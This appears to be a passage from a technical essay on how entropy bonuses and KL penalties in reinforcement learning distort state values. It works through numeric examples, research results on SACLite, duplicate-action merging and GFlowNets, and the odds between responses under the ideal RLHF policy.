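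A soft agent sometimes chooses a smaller menu over a larger one that contains it, whereas a person who wants flexibility would take the larger one. Suppose the agent can enter a room with one action worth 0.9 or a room with actions worth 0.9 and 0. At α = 1, it takes the first room 42% of the time, because in the equivalent model entering a room gets a shock too. Frick and colleagues prove that when every action gets an independent shock, the probability of choosing the smaller menu is always above zero and below one half. If the extra option is the better one on average, larger shocks make the smaller menu more likely to be chosen, although greater uncertainty about tastes ought to make flexibility more attractive.

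An agent with a fixed reward function observes no such shocks. If it samples its actions from the softmax distribution, it chooses each action as often as an agent that observes shocks, but it doesn't get the benefit of choosing each action when that action is better. It takes the worse action on 29% of visits and collects 0.64 on average. If payoffs do vary and the agent can observe them, the designer can include them in the state and use the ordinary Bellman equation.

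### Errors in place of tastes

The shocks could also be mistakes in estimating each action's payoff. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) describes a person choosing among QR codes that each pay one euro per black square. In a few seconds, the person can check only a few squares of each code. The payoffs are fixed, but the person's estimates of them are noisy, and if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula. More time makes the errors smaller, which lowers the temperature.

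Learning agents make estimation errors too. Garg and colleagues trained a Soft Actor-Critic agent to make a simulated cheetah run, and measured how far its Q-values were from its estimates one step later. The errors were skewed, and a Gumbel curve fitted them better than a normal one. They attribute this to Q-learning repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates, because the maximum of many independent errors tends toward a Gumbel distribution. They caution that real errors are correlated across states and actions, which may weaken the effect.

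This could explain why something like the log-sum-exp appears in an agent's estimates when nobody added an entropy bonus, but it doesn't make extra actions desirable. Suppose the agent in the room takes whichever action has the higher estimate, and the errors are centered Gumbel shocks of scale 1. The winning estimate averages 1.24 but the agent earns an average of 0.64, so it overestimates by 0.60.

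Frick and colleagues similarly object to economists who call the shocks mistakes but still let the person count them as future gains. They point to a model by Shaowei Ke in which the person doesn't count them. If the shocks aren't counted, the room is worth 0.64, so adding the bad action lowered its value.

### Rewards that may be wrong

A designer who isn't sure of the reward function might want an agent that does reasonably well under many versions of it. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an agent maximizing reward plus entropy is also maximizing its worst-case reward against an imagined adversary, who sees the policy and then alters the rewards. For a single state at temperature α, the adversary may replace r with any r′ that satisfies

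Σ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 1

The worst reward function for the agent is r′(a) = r(a) − α log π(a). Averaging it over the policy gives the expected original reward plus α times the policy's entropy, which is the soft objective.

If there are at least two actions, every term in the sum must be below 1, so the adversary has to raise every reward and can't choose the original reward function. In the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0, it raises the first by 0.34 and the second by 1.24, so that both are worth 1.24. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, conclude that an entropy bonus makes a policy robust only to increases in reward.

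They fix this by using a KL penalty. Converted to this notation, since they write β for the inverse of the KL strength, the constraint is

Σ π_ref(a) exp((r(a) − r′(a))/β) ≤ 1

Now the adversary may leave the rewards alone, or lower some if it raises others. In the worst case, it lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does and raises the reward of those the agent takes less often. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses evenly between the two actions, it lowers the reward of 0.9 by 0.35 and raises the reward of 0 by 0.55. Both actions then have a reward of 0.55, which is the room's soft value, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy.

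Whether a spare action protects the agent depends on the reference:

- **Fixed reference.** Suppose the designer blocks the worse action but leaves the even reference as it was. The adversary can attach an enormous reward to the blocked action, which the agent can never collect, and in exchange cut the good action by log 2. Once the agent can take the second action, that trade becomes expensive for the adversary, which is why unblocking the action raised the room's value in the earlier example. Here the bad action really is a hedge.
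- **Renormalized reference.** In a room with one action, the reference takes it every time and the adversary can't lower its reward at all. Adding a second action gives the adversary something to trade with, so the value falls.
- **Entropy bonus.** Adding the action raises the value because the agent can now mix its actions and the adversary has to raise both rewards. The increase comes from those forced raises, so it offers no protection against a reward that turns out lower than expected.

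Another problem is that the adversary sets a separate reward for each label, even when the labels belong to clones, two actions with the same consequences. If the true reward depends only on consequences, clones must have the same reward, and no real error could give them different ones.

Designers sometimes get reward functions wrong, and Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as a case where this matters. They guarantee that the agent earns at least the value of its regularized objective under any reward function in the permitted set. But that set comes from the mathematics of the penalty, not from evidence about which errors are likely. In one of their grid worlds, the agent gets 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving onto it and raises the reward for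 moving toward the water. The guarantee is of little use to a designer who isn't worried about that kind of mistake.

Experiments by Eysenbach and Levine better support the claim of robustness to changes in the environment. They trained simulated robot arms to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained on reward alone always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the agent trained with the entropy bonus used many routes and often got around it. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and they moved the hole to the worst position they could find. Both agents coped with small shifts and failed when the hole moved more than 2 cm, but only the entropy-trained agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm.

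Agents did better in these tests when there was more than one good way to do the task and they sampled among those ways. This is a reason to value a second good route more than best-element valuation does, but not to value an action that does badly in every environment the agent might face. The theorem for changed environments also requires the agent to train on a more pessimistic reward function than the one the designer cares about.

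### Choosing carefully takes effort

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it finished considering every escape route. In their theory, an agent starts from a habit, the reference policy, and incurs a cost for departing from it. They assume that narrowing down the possibilities has a higher cost when the remaining ones were less probable, and that the costs of successive steps add up. The cost must then be proportional to −log p, where p is the probability of what remains, so halving the possibilities always has the same cost. The total cost of moving from the habit to a policy π is β KL(π‖π_ref), and the value of a state is the soft value under a KL penalty. With a uniform habit over the menu, this is the case κ = 1 on Fudenberg and Strzalecki's scale.

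The formula has been connected to random search, in which the agent draws options from its habit, remembers the best one so far and stops when another draw isn't worth the cost. More draws correspond to a smaller β. In an example with payoffs from 1 to 10 and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the agent should stop after about 35 draws.

Bad options make such a search less likely to find a good action. If half the draws in the room turn up the action worth 0, an agent that stops after two draws misses the good action a quarter of the time, and its expected value falls from 0.90 to 0.675. But Ortega and Braun note that changing the set of options may change both the habit and β, so their theory doesn't settle whether a designer who adds an action should keep the reference fixed or renormalize it.

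Matějka and McKay answer that question by letting the agent choose its own reference. Their agent is unsure of the payoffs and can buy information before it acts. The price is λ times the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, which is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions it would need to ask on average. If the true payoffs are v, the best strategy takes action a with probability

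P(a) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

where P₀(a) is how often the agent takes a on average, before it learns anything. This is the softmax policy under a KL penalty, with P₀ as the reference. But P₀ is part of the agent's plan, and the best plan picks the P₀ that gives the highest expected soft value. The agent can set P₀ to zero for any action it doesn't want, at no cost, so an extra option never makes it worse off.

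An action that is worse than another in every possible situation gets zero probability and adds no value. An action that always has the same payoff as another adds no value either. In one of their examples, a traveler choosing between a train, a red bus and a blue bus knows that the buses are equally fast, but not how fast, and can ignore one of them. If the agent already knows all the payoffs, it has nothing to learn, so P₀ puts all its weight on the best action and the menu is worth exactly as much as that action. This theory therefore implies best-element valuation when the Q-values are known.

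An action can matter by making information worth gathering. Suppose λ = 1.5 and one action always pays 0.5, while a second pays 0 with probability 60% and 1 otherwise. The agent takes the sure 0.5 without investigating. Now add a third action that pays 10 when the second pays 0, and −10 when the second pays 1. It is now worth finding out which case holds, and the agent takes the second action about 40% of the time, whereas before it never did. For an ordinary softmax agent with fixed Q-values, adding an action can't make another action more likely.

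Choices alone may not reveal whether they result from information costs or changing tastes. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show that, for given prior beliefs, a model of costly information can produce the same choice probabilities as any model with additive payoff shocks, if the information cost has the right form.

For most trained agents, a KL penalty doesn't measure the effort of making a sharper choice, because a policy network does the same amount of computation to produce a 99–1 split between two actions as an even one. An agent that searches through plans or pays for measurements does use real resources, and its designer can penalize that use directly.

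### A training aid

Brekelmans and colleagues list better optimization among the usual reasons for regularizing a policy. An agent that settles on a poor action too early rarely tries the alternatives, so it collects little data about them. Its training signal also becomes very weak. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.9, but the agent takes it with probability p = 0.001. If the policy is a softmax over adjustable scores, the gradient of expected reward, which determines how fast training raises the better action's score, is

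p(1 − p) × 0.9

or about 0.0009. An entropy bonus with α = 1 adds log((1 − p)/p), here 6.9, to the 0.9, which makes the push nearly nine times as strong. The extra term shrinks as p rises and turns negative above one half. At p = 0.71 it cancels the 0.9 completely, and the agent stops improving. The bonus that rescued it early in training now keeps it from taking the better action every time.

If the bonus serves only this purpose, the agent isn't meant to value it. The room is then worth 0.90 with or without the bad action, and the extra 0.34 is an error that the training method introduced. Eysenbach and Levine note that many popular implementations adjust the temperature α automatically during training to keep the policy's entropy at a required level. This fits the reading above, because if α expressed how much the ability to choose is worth, it would make little sense to change it whenever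 the policy became too predictable.

### What to do with the bonus after training

A room starts with a single action worth 0.9. The next table shows the room's value after a designer adds a second action. The temperature, the KL strength and the scale of the shocks are all 1.

| Reading | After adding an action worth 0 | After adding a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tastes, one shock per action | 1.24 | 1.59 |
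| Estimation errors, counting only what the agent earns | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Wrong rewards, entropy version | 1.24 | 1.59 |
| Wrong rewards or costly effort, uniform renormalized reference | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Costly information, known payoffs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Training aid | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If tastes or payoffs really vary, the designer should let the agent observe them before it acts and then drop the bonus. If the shocks are estimation errors, the designer should reduce them and leave them out of the agent's forecasts of its own success.

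A designer who wants protection against wrong rewards should keep both the penalty and the agent's sampling. With an even reference and β = 1, the soft-optimal policy in the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0 guarantees 0.55 against the adversary, while always taking the better action guarantees only 0.21. The designer should also choose a reference that reflects the reward errors they expect. If the concern is effort, the objective should penalize the computation or information the agent uses, and a policy network that has finished training would incur little penalty.

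If the bonus was only a training aid, the designer should lower the temperature to zero and recompute the Q-values without the bonus. Acting greedily on the old Q-values isn't enough, because they still include the bonus the agent expected to collect later, which is why the greedy agent in the two-door example passed up 1.0 for 0.9. None of these readings justifies acting greedily on Q-values that include the bonus, unless the bonus is too small to change which action ranks first.

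## Do trained agents favor states with more actions, and can this be removed?

Trained agents favor states where acting at random loses little reward, and in several experiments this badly hurt their performance. In most of those experiments, every state has the same actions, so the most direct evidence on whether agents favor states with more actions comes from one task, molecule design. Researchers have tried lowering the temperature in states with many actions, merging duplicate actions, correcting the reward, and removing entropy from the value. Each fixes part of the problem, but none makes a state's value depend only on its best action as long as the values describe an agent that chooses randomly among its actions.

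### Dividing the temperature by log n

Mohammadpour and colleagues start with an agent that chooses between two routes to the end of an episode. One route is direct. The other passes through a junction with n onward actions, all equally good. Both routes earn the same reward, and there is no discounting. The junction adds α log n to the soft value of its route, so the agent takes the direct route with probability

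1 / (1 + exp(log n)) = 1/(n + 1)

With one onward action, the agent takes the direct route 50% of the time. With nine, it does so 10% of the time, and with 99, only 1%. The temperature cancels out of these probabilities, so lowering it doesn't help unless it reaches zero.

Their remedy divides the temperature α by the regularizer's range, which they define as the gap between its largest and smallest values for a given set of available actions. For entropy over n actions, the range is log n, so an even choice among n equally good actions earns a bonus of α, regardless of n.

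In the example, the junction now adds α for any n of 2 or more. The opening choice has two options, so its temperature is α/log 2, and the direct route gets

1 / (1 + exp(log 2)) = 1/3

The probability no longer depends on n, but it isn't the 1/2 that mellowmax would give, because the agent still gets a bonus for having a choice. The formula is also undefined for a single action, because log 1 is zero. If we give a single action no bonus, the direct route's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the junction gains its second action and stays there as more actions are added.

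Because the temperature now varies with the number of available actions, the agent's preferences do too. An even split between two actions gets an entropy bonus of α when only those two are available, but α/2 when four are. Adding a terrible action can therefore lower a state's value. At α = 1, a state with two actions worth 0 has a value of 1, and adding a third worth −100 lowers that to 0.63. IIA also fails. The odds between an action worth 0.9 and one worth 0 are 1.87 to 1 when they are the only two, and 2.69 to 1 when any third action is added.

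### Loops, grids and molecules

The division does prevent some serious failures. In the earlier example with one exit and n loops, eight loops made the state's value infinite. With the divided temperature, the agent takes the exit 90% of the time. Mohammadpour and colleagues show that in undiscounted problems with deterministic transitions, the value stays finite whenever every reward is below −α. The entropy bonus is at most α per step, so going around a loop always lowers the agent's total.

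The test environment is a grid with n dimensions. The agent has 2n actions, each of which moves it one step forward or back along one dimension, and it loses 1 per step until it reaches the far corner. At α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, ordinary soft Q-learning took a very long time to finish once the grid had more than six dimensions, because the agent can then earn more entropy bonus by wandering than it loses in step penalties. In six dimensions it has 12 actions, and a random step earns at most 0.4 × log 12, or 0.99, in entropy. In seven dimensions it has 14 actions, and the maximum rises to 1.06. With the divided temperature, the agent can earn at most 0.4 in entropy per step, and it stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

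For continuous actions, entropy depends on the units. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w, so expressing a robot's acceleration in different units changes the entropy bonus. The entropy is negative when w is below 1. On the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, Mohammadpour and colleagues found that dividing a fixed temperature of 0.25 by the range did not reduce test rewards and in many cases raised them.

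An automatically adjusted temperature has a similar problem with units. Soft Actor-Critic's usual entropy target is −1 per action dimension. If every action must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, even a uniform policy has an entropy of only log 0.2, or −1.61, per dimension. No temperature can then reach the target, so the temperature keeps rising. In experiments, unreachable targets led to very high temperatures and the agent failed to learn. The target in those experiments was set at about 77% of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy to that of a uniform one, so it changes with the width of the action interval.

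Only the molecule task has states with different numbers of available actions. The agent joins fragments and may stop whenever it has a valid molecule, and some partial molecules allow many more attachments than others. Mohammadpour and colleagues report that the agent trained with ordinary soft Q-learning favored paths through the partial molecules that allow more attachments. With the divided temperature, the agent's median reward was higher throughout training, and it found many dissimilar molecules with high rewards.

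This fits their explanation, but dividing the temperature by log n also lowers it overall, by a factor of 4.6 with 100 actions. A lower temperature would probably increase reward even if every state had the same number of actions, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to hubs.

### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose a commuter likes the train and the bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half of its red buses blue. This doesn't change the trip, so the commuter should still take the train half the time. But a softmax policy that treats red and blue buses as separate options gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the commuter takes the bus two thirds of the time.

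Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. It is the same clone problem that overlapping routes caused earlier. Changing the temperature doesn't solve it, because three equally good options each get a probability of one third at any temperature.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem by rewarding variety in where the agent goes next instead of variety in which action it takes. In a deterministic environment, they replace the usual −log π(a|s) in the entropy bonus with

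−log( π(a|s) + η(s, a) )

where η(s, a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. This is the ordinary entropy bonus on a shorter menu, where all actions with the same result count as one. In their example, two of three actions lead to the same state. A uniform policy goes there two thirds of the time and has a next-state entropy of 0.64. The maximum, 0.69, requires the two actions to share a probability of one half, but it doesn't matter how they divide it.

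Calculating η requires knowing which actions are duplicates. Baram and colleagues train a network to predict which action the agent took, given the states before and after. If the network assigns significant probability to several actions, those actions are interchangeable in that state. Predicting an action is usually easier than predicting the next state, because there are far fewer actions than states.

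In a random environment, the entropy of the next state comes from both the environment's noise and the agent's choice of action. The noise is left out, since an agent rewarded for it would seek out states where it has little control. The remainder is, on average, the mutual information between action and next state, which measures how much the choice of action affects what happens.

One test of the method used a maze of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner, the goal is in the top left, and the actions are up, down, left and n copies of right. With 35 copies, a uniform policy moves right 92% of the time and left less than 3% of the time. As n grew, Soft Actor-Critic stopped reaching the goal and wandered near its starting point, while the agent with the corrected bonus still reached it. The copies hinder exploration by biasing the agent's random moves to the right. They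 don't favor one room over another, because every state in this maze has the same actions.

On simulated robots, the correction helped considerably when rewards were sparse and made little difference when they were frequent, which also suggests that its main benefit is better exploration. Baram and colleagues also improved results on Atari games, but they used a version of Q-learning that has no entropy bonus and only shares experience among equivalent actions. Those gains show that duplicate actions slow learning, but they are weak evidence about soft values.

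The method merges actions only if they lead to the same state in one step, so two routes that separate for a few steps and then meet again still count as two.

### Counting the paths to an object

This double counting becomes severe when an agent builds something piece by piece. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, give the general formula. Let R(x) stand for exp(reward/α) and n(x) for the number of paths to object x. With deterministic steps and no discounting, an entropy-regularized agent builds x with probability

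n(x)R(x) / Σ n(y)R(y)

where the sum covers every object y that the agent could build.

The factor n(x) can be very large. If an agent can add k fragments in any order, k! paths lead to the finished molecule, which is 6 for three fragments and 40,320 for eight. The three-fragment molecule would need a reward 8.8α higher than the eight-fragment one to be equally likely. Real molecules allow fewer orders, since each fragment must attach to something already there, but Bengio and colleagues still warn that larger molecules can become exponentially more likely merely because more paths lead to them.

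They proposed a different kind of model, the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It treats probability as a liquid that flows from the empty object through all the partial ones. The inflow to every partial object must equal its outflow, and the flow out of each finished object x must equal R(x). The agent chooses each action in proportion to the flow along it. The flows along all the paths to x add up to R(x), so the agent builds x with probability proportional to R(x), regardless of how many paths lead to it. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, extended the theory and concluded that entropy-regularized reinforcement learning gives the same result only when each object has a single path.

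Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, show that the equivalence is more general if one changes the rewards. For each partial object s′, choose any probability distribution P_B(s|s′) over the states s that could have come just before it. Then add

α log P_B(s|s′)

to the reward for the step from s to s′. Tiapkin and colleagues set α to 1, and Deleu and colleagues give the version for any temperature.

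This works because P_B defines a random walk backward from a finished object x. Multiplying the values of P_B along a path gives the probability that the walk takes that path. The walk must take some path, so these probabilities sum to 1 over all paths to x. The extra reward multiplies each path's weight by its probability, so the total weight of the paths to x is R(x), however many paths there are.

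The correction needs the factor α. Suppose two paths lead to the same object and P_B gives each a probability of one half. If a designer adds log P_B without multiplying it by α, each path counts as (1/2)^(1/α) of an object, so the two together count as half an object at α = 0.5 and as 1.41 objects at α = 2. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the experiments in the original GFlowNet paper trained the entropy-regularized agents with coefficients other than 1 and no correction, which explains why those agents ended up biased.

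Deleu and colleagues also prove that only the total correction along a path matters, so a designer can spread it over the steps in any way. No correction is needed if every object has the same number of paths leading to it, as when an agent fills in a fixed set of variables in any order.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a corrected soft agent that approached the target distribution faster than three GFlowNet methods on two- and four-dimensional grids when all of them used a uniform P_B. On a molecule task with about 10¹⁶ states and 100 to 2,000 actions in each, the agent's probabilities tracked the rewards better than two of the methods' did and about as well as the third's. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of them.

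Deleu and colleagues trained agents to build evolutionary trees from six sets of biological sequences. With the correction, the correlation between a tree's reward and the logarithm of its probability ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for soft Q-learning and from 0.60 to 0.96 for a discrete version of Soft Actor-Critic. The correction guarantees the right distribution only if training finds the optimal policy, and Soft Actor-Critic often did not find it.

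The correction is also limited to deterministic environments. Deleu and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to guarantee the right distribution when transitions are random and an object can be reached by several paths. Even where the correction works, it removes only the double counting. The starting state's value becomes α log Σ R(x), which counts every object once, including the bad ones, so a state is still more valuable if it can lead to a thousand different useless molecules.

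### Taking entropy out of the value

Soft Actor-Critic trains a policy network, the actor, and a network that estimates Q-values, the critic. The actor gets an entropy bonus for spreading its probability across actions in the current state, and the critic's estimates include the entropy bonuses the agent expects later. Only the bonuses in the critic's estimates raise the value of actions that lead to states where the agent can act randomly.

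Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated entropy's role in the actor from its role in the critic. Their variant SACLite keeps entropy in the actor's update but removes it from the critic. SACZero keeps it in both, but subtracts a running average from the critic's entropy bonuses so that they average zero.

A simple problem shows what can go wrong without these changes. An agent starts at one end of a corridor with five positions and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the other end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only actions of at least 0.8 move it toward the other end. A uniform policy has an entropy of log 2, so at α = 0.2 the agent earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step. This is more than the 0.05 it loses, so the agent does best by never leaving the corridor. Ending the episode in effect puts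 the agent in a state with no actions, where it can't earn any entropy bonus.

Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation. In their experiment, Soft Actor-Critic with a fixed temperature made little progress, while SACLite and SACZero learned to end the episode. With a self-adjusting temperature, Soft Actor-Critic eventually succeeded every time, but learned more slowly than the other two. When they changed the problem so that reaching the end didn't stop the episode, all three did equally well. A bonus that is the same at every step affects behavior only if the agent can influence how many steps there are. If the range of actions is narrow enough to make entropy negative, the agent may instead end episodes too early.

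The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by walking forward and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million steps of training, the Soft Actor-Critic agent began doing the splits, which kept it from falling and let it collect the entropy bonus without moving forward. By about 1.2 million steps, the automatic adjustment had sharply cut the bonus, but the agent was still struggling at two million. SACLite and SACZero soon got past this behavior.

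Yu and colleagues then compared the methods on 26 tasks, using the automatic temperature:

| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 with a robot arm | Soft Actor-Critic much worse than SACLite at pushing and at picking up and placing a box |
| 4 with a walker, a lander or a racing car | SACLite did well on all four |
| 4 with running or hopping robots | Little difference |
| 8 from the DeepMind Control suite | SACLite much better on three, about equal on five |
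| 6 with a safety limit | Soft Actor-Critic learned more slowly on four; on the other two it rarely succeeded and still broke the limit at the end |

On the pushing task, SACZero did as well as SACLite, so the problem there was probably the average bonus, which keeps changing during training. SACZero did worse than SACLite at sliding a puck and at picking up and placing a box. Subtracting the average bonus leaves the differences between states in place, so on those tasks the agent probably still favored states where it could act more randomly.

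They also checked whether SACLite loses the robustness that people often credit to maximum-entropy training. They trained agents to cross an open area and then added an L-shaped wall. With the wall, Soft Actor-Critic averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite averaged 9.68. The best possible return without the wall was about 10.3. This is only one small task, but it suggests that the robustness Eysenbach and Levine found may come from sampling varied actions, which SACLite also does.

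Yu and colleagues note that Schulman and colleagues had earlier found, on six Atari games, that including entropy in the value worked as well as leaving it out, or possibly better. A larger and more recent test supports removing it. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) started with the discrete-action version of Soft Actor-Critic, which does poorly on Atari, and removed entropy from the critic but changed nothing else. Performance improved substantially across 20 games, with five training runs for each. The simplified agent also beat two earlier, more complicated fixes.

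An Atari game offers the same actions in every state, so differences in the number of actions can't explain this result. One possible explanation is that the choice of action matters more in some states than in others. Where it makes no difference, the agent can choose at random and collect the full entropy bonus without losing any reward, so a critic that includes entropy will overvalue those states.

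### When precision matters

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a bad state with a wide range of equally good actions, looked for the same problem in realistic control tasks where, at some moments, only a narrow range of actions avoids disaster. Soft Actor-Critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. On the quadrotor, Soft Actor-Critic learned quickly with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics.

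The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone doesn't show that entropy caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an additional critic without entropy on the data that the Soft Actor-Critic agent had collected. At one point, when the vehicle was about to leave its path, this critic gave high values only to a small set of actions that steered it back. The soft critic gave higher values to a broad region of actions that took the vehicle further off course.

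The paper then introduces a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that uses the plain critic wherever the two critics' values differ greatly. This mostly corrected the behavior of both the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is better evidence that entropy caused the problem. The paper doesn't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics over the whole range of actions is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

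Entropy helped on other tasks. Soft Actor-Critic beat PPO at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. In the hopping task, the soft critic favored leaning forward, which the plain critic rated poorly at that stage of training. This risky move led the agent to a better way of hopping. Removing entropy from the value everywhere could prevent such discoveries.

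### Which remedies restore best-element valuation?

The room from the earlier examples starts with one action worth 0.9, and α = 1. The table shows how much the room's value changes under each remedy when a designer adds an action worth 0, a clone of the original action, or a thousand actions worth −5 that lead to different results. For SACZero, the running average stays fixed.

| Method | Action worth 0 | Clone | Thousand actions worth −5 |
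|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy bonus | +0.34 | +0.69 | +1.32 |
| Temperature divided by log n | +0.62 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Duplicates merged, or reward corrected for paths | +0.34 | 0 | +1.32 |
| Zero-mean bonus (SACZero) | +0.34 | +0.69 | +1.32 |
| No entropy in the value (SACLite) | −0.26 | 0 | −4.32 |
| Best-element valuation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the entropy bonus by log n, where n is the number of actions, stops a long list of bad actions from adding up to a large bonus. But when there are only two actions, it makes the bonus larger, because log 2 is less than 1 and dividing by it raises the temperature. Merging duplicates and correcting for paths solve only the clone problem. SACZero shifts every state's value by the same amount, which removes the agent's reluctance to finish an episode but doesn't change how two rooms compare.

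SACLite removes the bonus altogether, but the critic still averages over a policy that sometimes takes bad actions, so the agent avoids states where it might make a mistake. In the two-door example, adding the action worth 0 behind door B raises the probability of door A from 0.525 to 0.589, whereas the ordinary bonus lowered it to 0.440. Adding that action behind door A instead lowers the value of the room there from 1.0 to 0.73. An agent that runs greedily on these values then takes door B and collects 0.9, even though it would have avoided the bad action behind door A and collected 1.0.

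These errors shrink quickly as the temperature falls. At α = 0.1, the action worth 0 lowers the room's value by only 0.0001 under SACLite. The ordinary bonus also handles that action almost correctly, but it still adds 0.069 for a clone, while SACLite adds nothing. So for an agent with a low final temperature, SACLite's practical advantage is in states with many equally good actions.

A designer who wants a state's value to depend only on its best action, at any temperature, can compute values with a hard maximum and use randomness only for exploration, as Q-learning does. The values then describe what the agent could earn by acting optimally. If the agent keeps sampling its actions after training, it will earn less than those values predict, and it will choose which states to enter without accounting for its own mistakes.

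## What does the effect mean for the policy that RLHF aims at?

RLHF aims at a policy under which the odds between any two responses don't depend on what else the model could write. But text the model almost never writes can still affect how it begins a response. The odds between two responses can change if a developer bans text one token at a time, or if the reward model learns from a different set of options.

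### The ideal policy

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a formula for the ideal RLHF policy, which is the earlier solution for a KL penalty applied to complete responses. For a prompt x, a response y with reward r(x, y) has probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two responses are therefore

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

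Suppose the reference policy generates y₁ four times as often as y₂, but y₂'s reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the ideal policy is still more likely to generate y₁, by 1.47 to 1. At β = 0.1, it is more likely to generate y₂, by about 5,500 to 1. Pitis points out that only the ratio of the reward scale to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

No third response appears in the formula, so IIA holds for complete responses.

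The set of available actions also rarely changes, because developers fix the model's vocabulary of tokens (words or parts of words) before reinforcement learning starts. Ordinary training therefore adds no new actions, so developers don't need to decide whether to renormalize the reference policy.

A language model writes one token at a time, so we can also treat each token as an action and each prefix, or unfinished response, as a state. Without discounting, this gives the same policy over complete responses, because the same cancellation occurs as in the two-door example. The cancellation fails for conversations in which a user or a software tool replies unpredictably, because the odds between two conversations can then depend on replies that the user or tool could have given but didn't.

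### Text the model almost never writes

The earlier formula for a KL penalty also gives the soft value of a prefix, if we treat every possible continuation as an action. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to begin a response with token A or token B. A leads to a single response, with reward 1. B leads to one of two equally likely responses, with rewards 1 and −10.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Ideal policy |
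|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 66.7% |
| B, good ending | 1 | 25% | 33.3% |
| B, bad ending | −10 | 25% | 0.0006% |

The ideal policy writes the bad response about once in 180,000 attempts. Yet prefix B is worth only 0.31, while prefix A is worth 1, and the policy begins with A twice as often as with B. If the bad response had a reward of 1, both prefixes would be worth 1 and the policy would choose them equally often. Lowering the bad response's reward to −1,000 would change almost nothing.

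Prefix B has a lower value because the policy must depart from the reference to avoid the bad ending, and this departure incurs a KL penalty of log 2. An entropy bonus imposes no such penalty. With α = 1 and no reference, prefix B would be worth 1.00002, so the policy would choose A and B almost equally often.

The 2:1 odds are less strange if we compare complete responses. The reference generates A's response twice as often as B's good one, and both have the same reward, so the ideal policy keeps those odds. A smaller β doesn't change them, because β only affects the odds between responses whose rewards differ. At β = 0.1, prefix B has a value of 0.93, but the odds are still 2:1. At β = 1, B's good response would need a reward of 1.69 to be as likely as A's.

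Small risks can add up in a long response. Suppose two ways to answer are equally good, and the reference starts each equally often. The first has 100 points, at each of which the reference has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake, and the second has none. The reference finishes the first way without a fatal mistake only 37% of the time, so the ideal policy completes the second way 2.7 times as often as the first, even if it would almost never make those mistakes. This caution is useful if the trained model still has some of the reference's weaknesses, but unnecessary if training has removed them.

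### Deleting the bad response

Suppose a developer bans the bad response before training. Whether the ban has any effect depends on how the developer rescales the reference, even though the ideal policy almost never writes that response.

If the developer rescales over complete responses, the remaining probabilities of 50% and 25% become 67% and 33%. The odds stay at 2:1, as they would without rescaling.

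If the developer rescales token by token, the first token is still A or B with equal probability. After B, only the good ending remains, so its probability rises from 50% to 100%, and the value of prefix B rises from 0.31 to 1. Both complete responses now have a reference probability of 50%, and the ideal odds become 1:1.

The ban can even reverse which of two responses is more likely. If the reference began with B 60% of the time, the ideal odds would be 4:3 in favor of A's response before the ban. After the ban, token-by-token rescaling would make the odds 3:2 in favor of B's response. IIA still holds at each token, since rescaling keeps the odds between the remaining tokens, but it fails for complete responses because banning a response that the policy almost never writes changes the odds between two others.

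### Top-k, top-p and grammars

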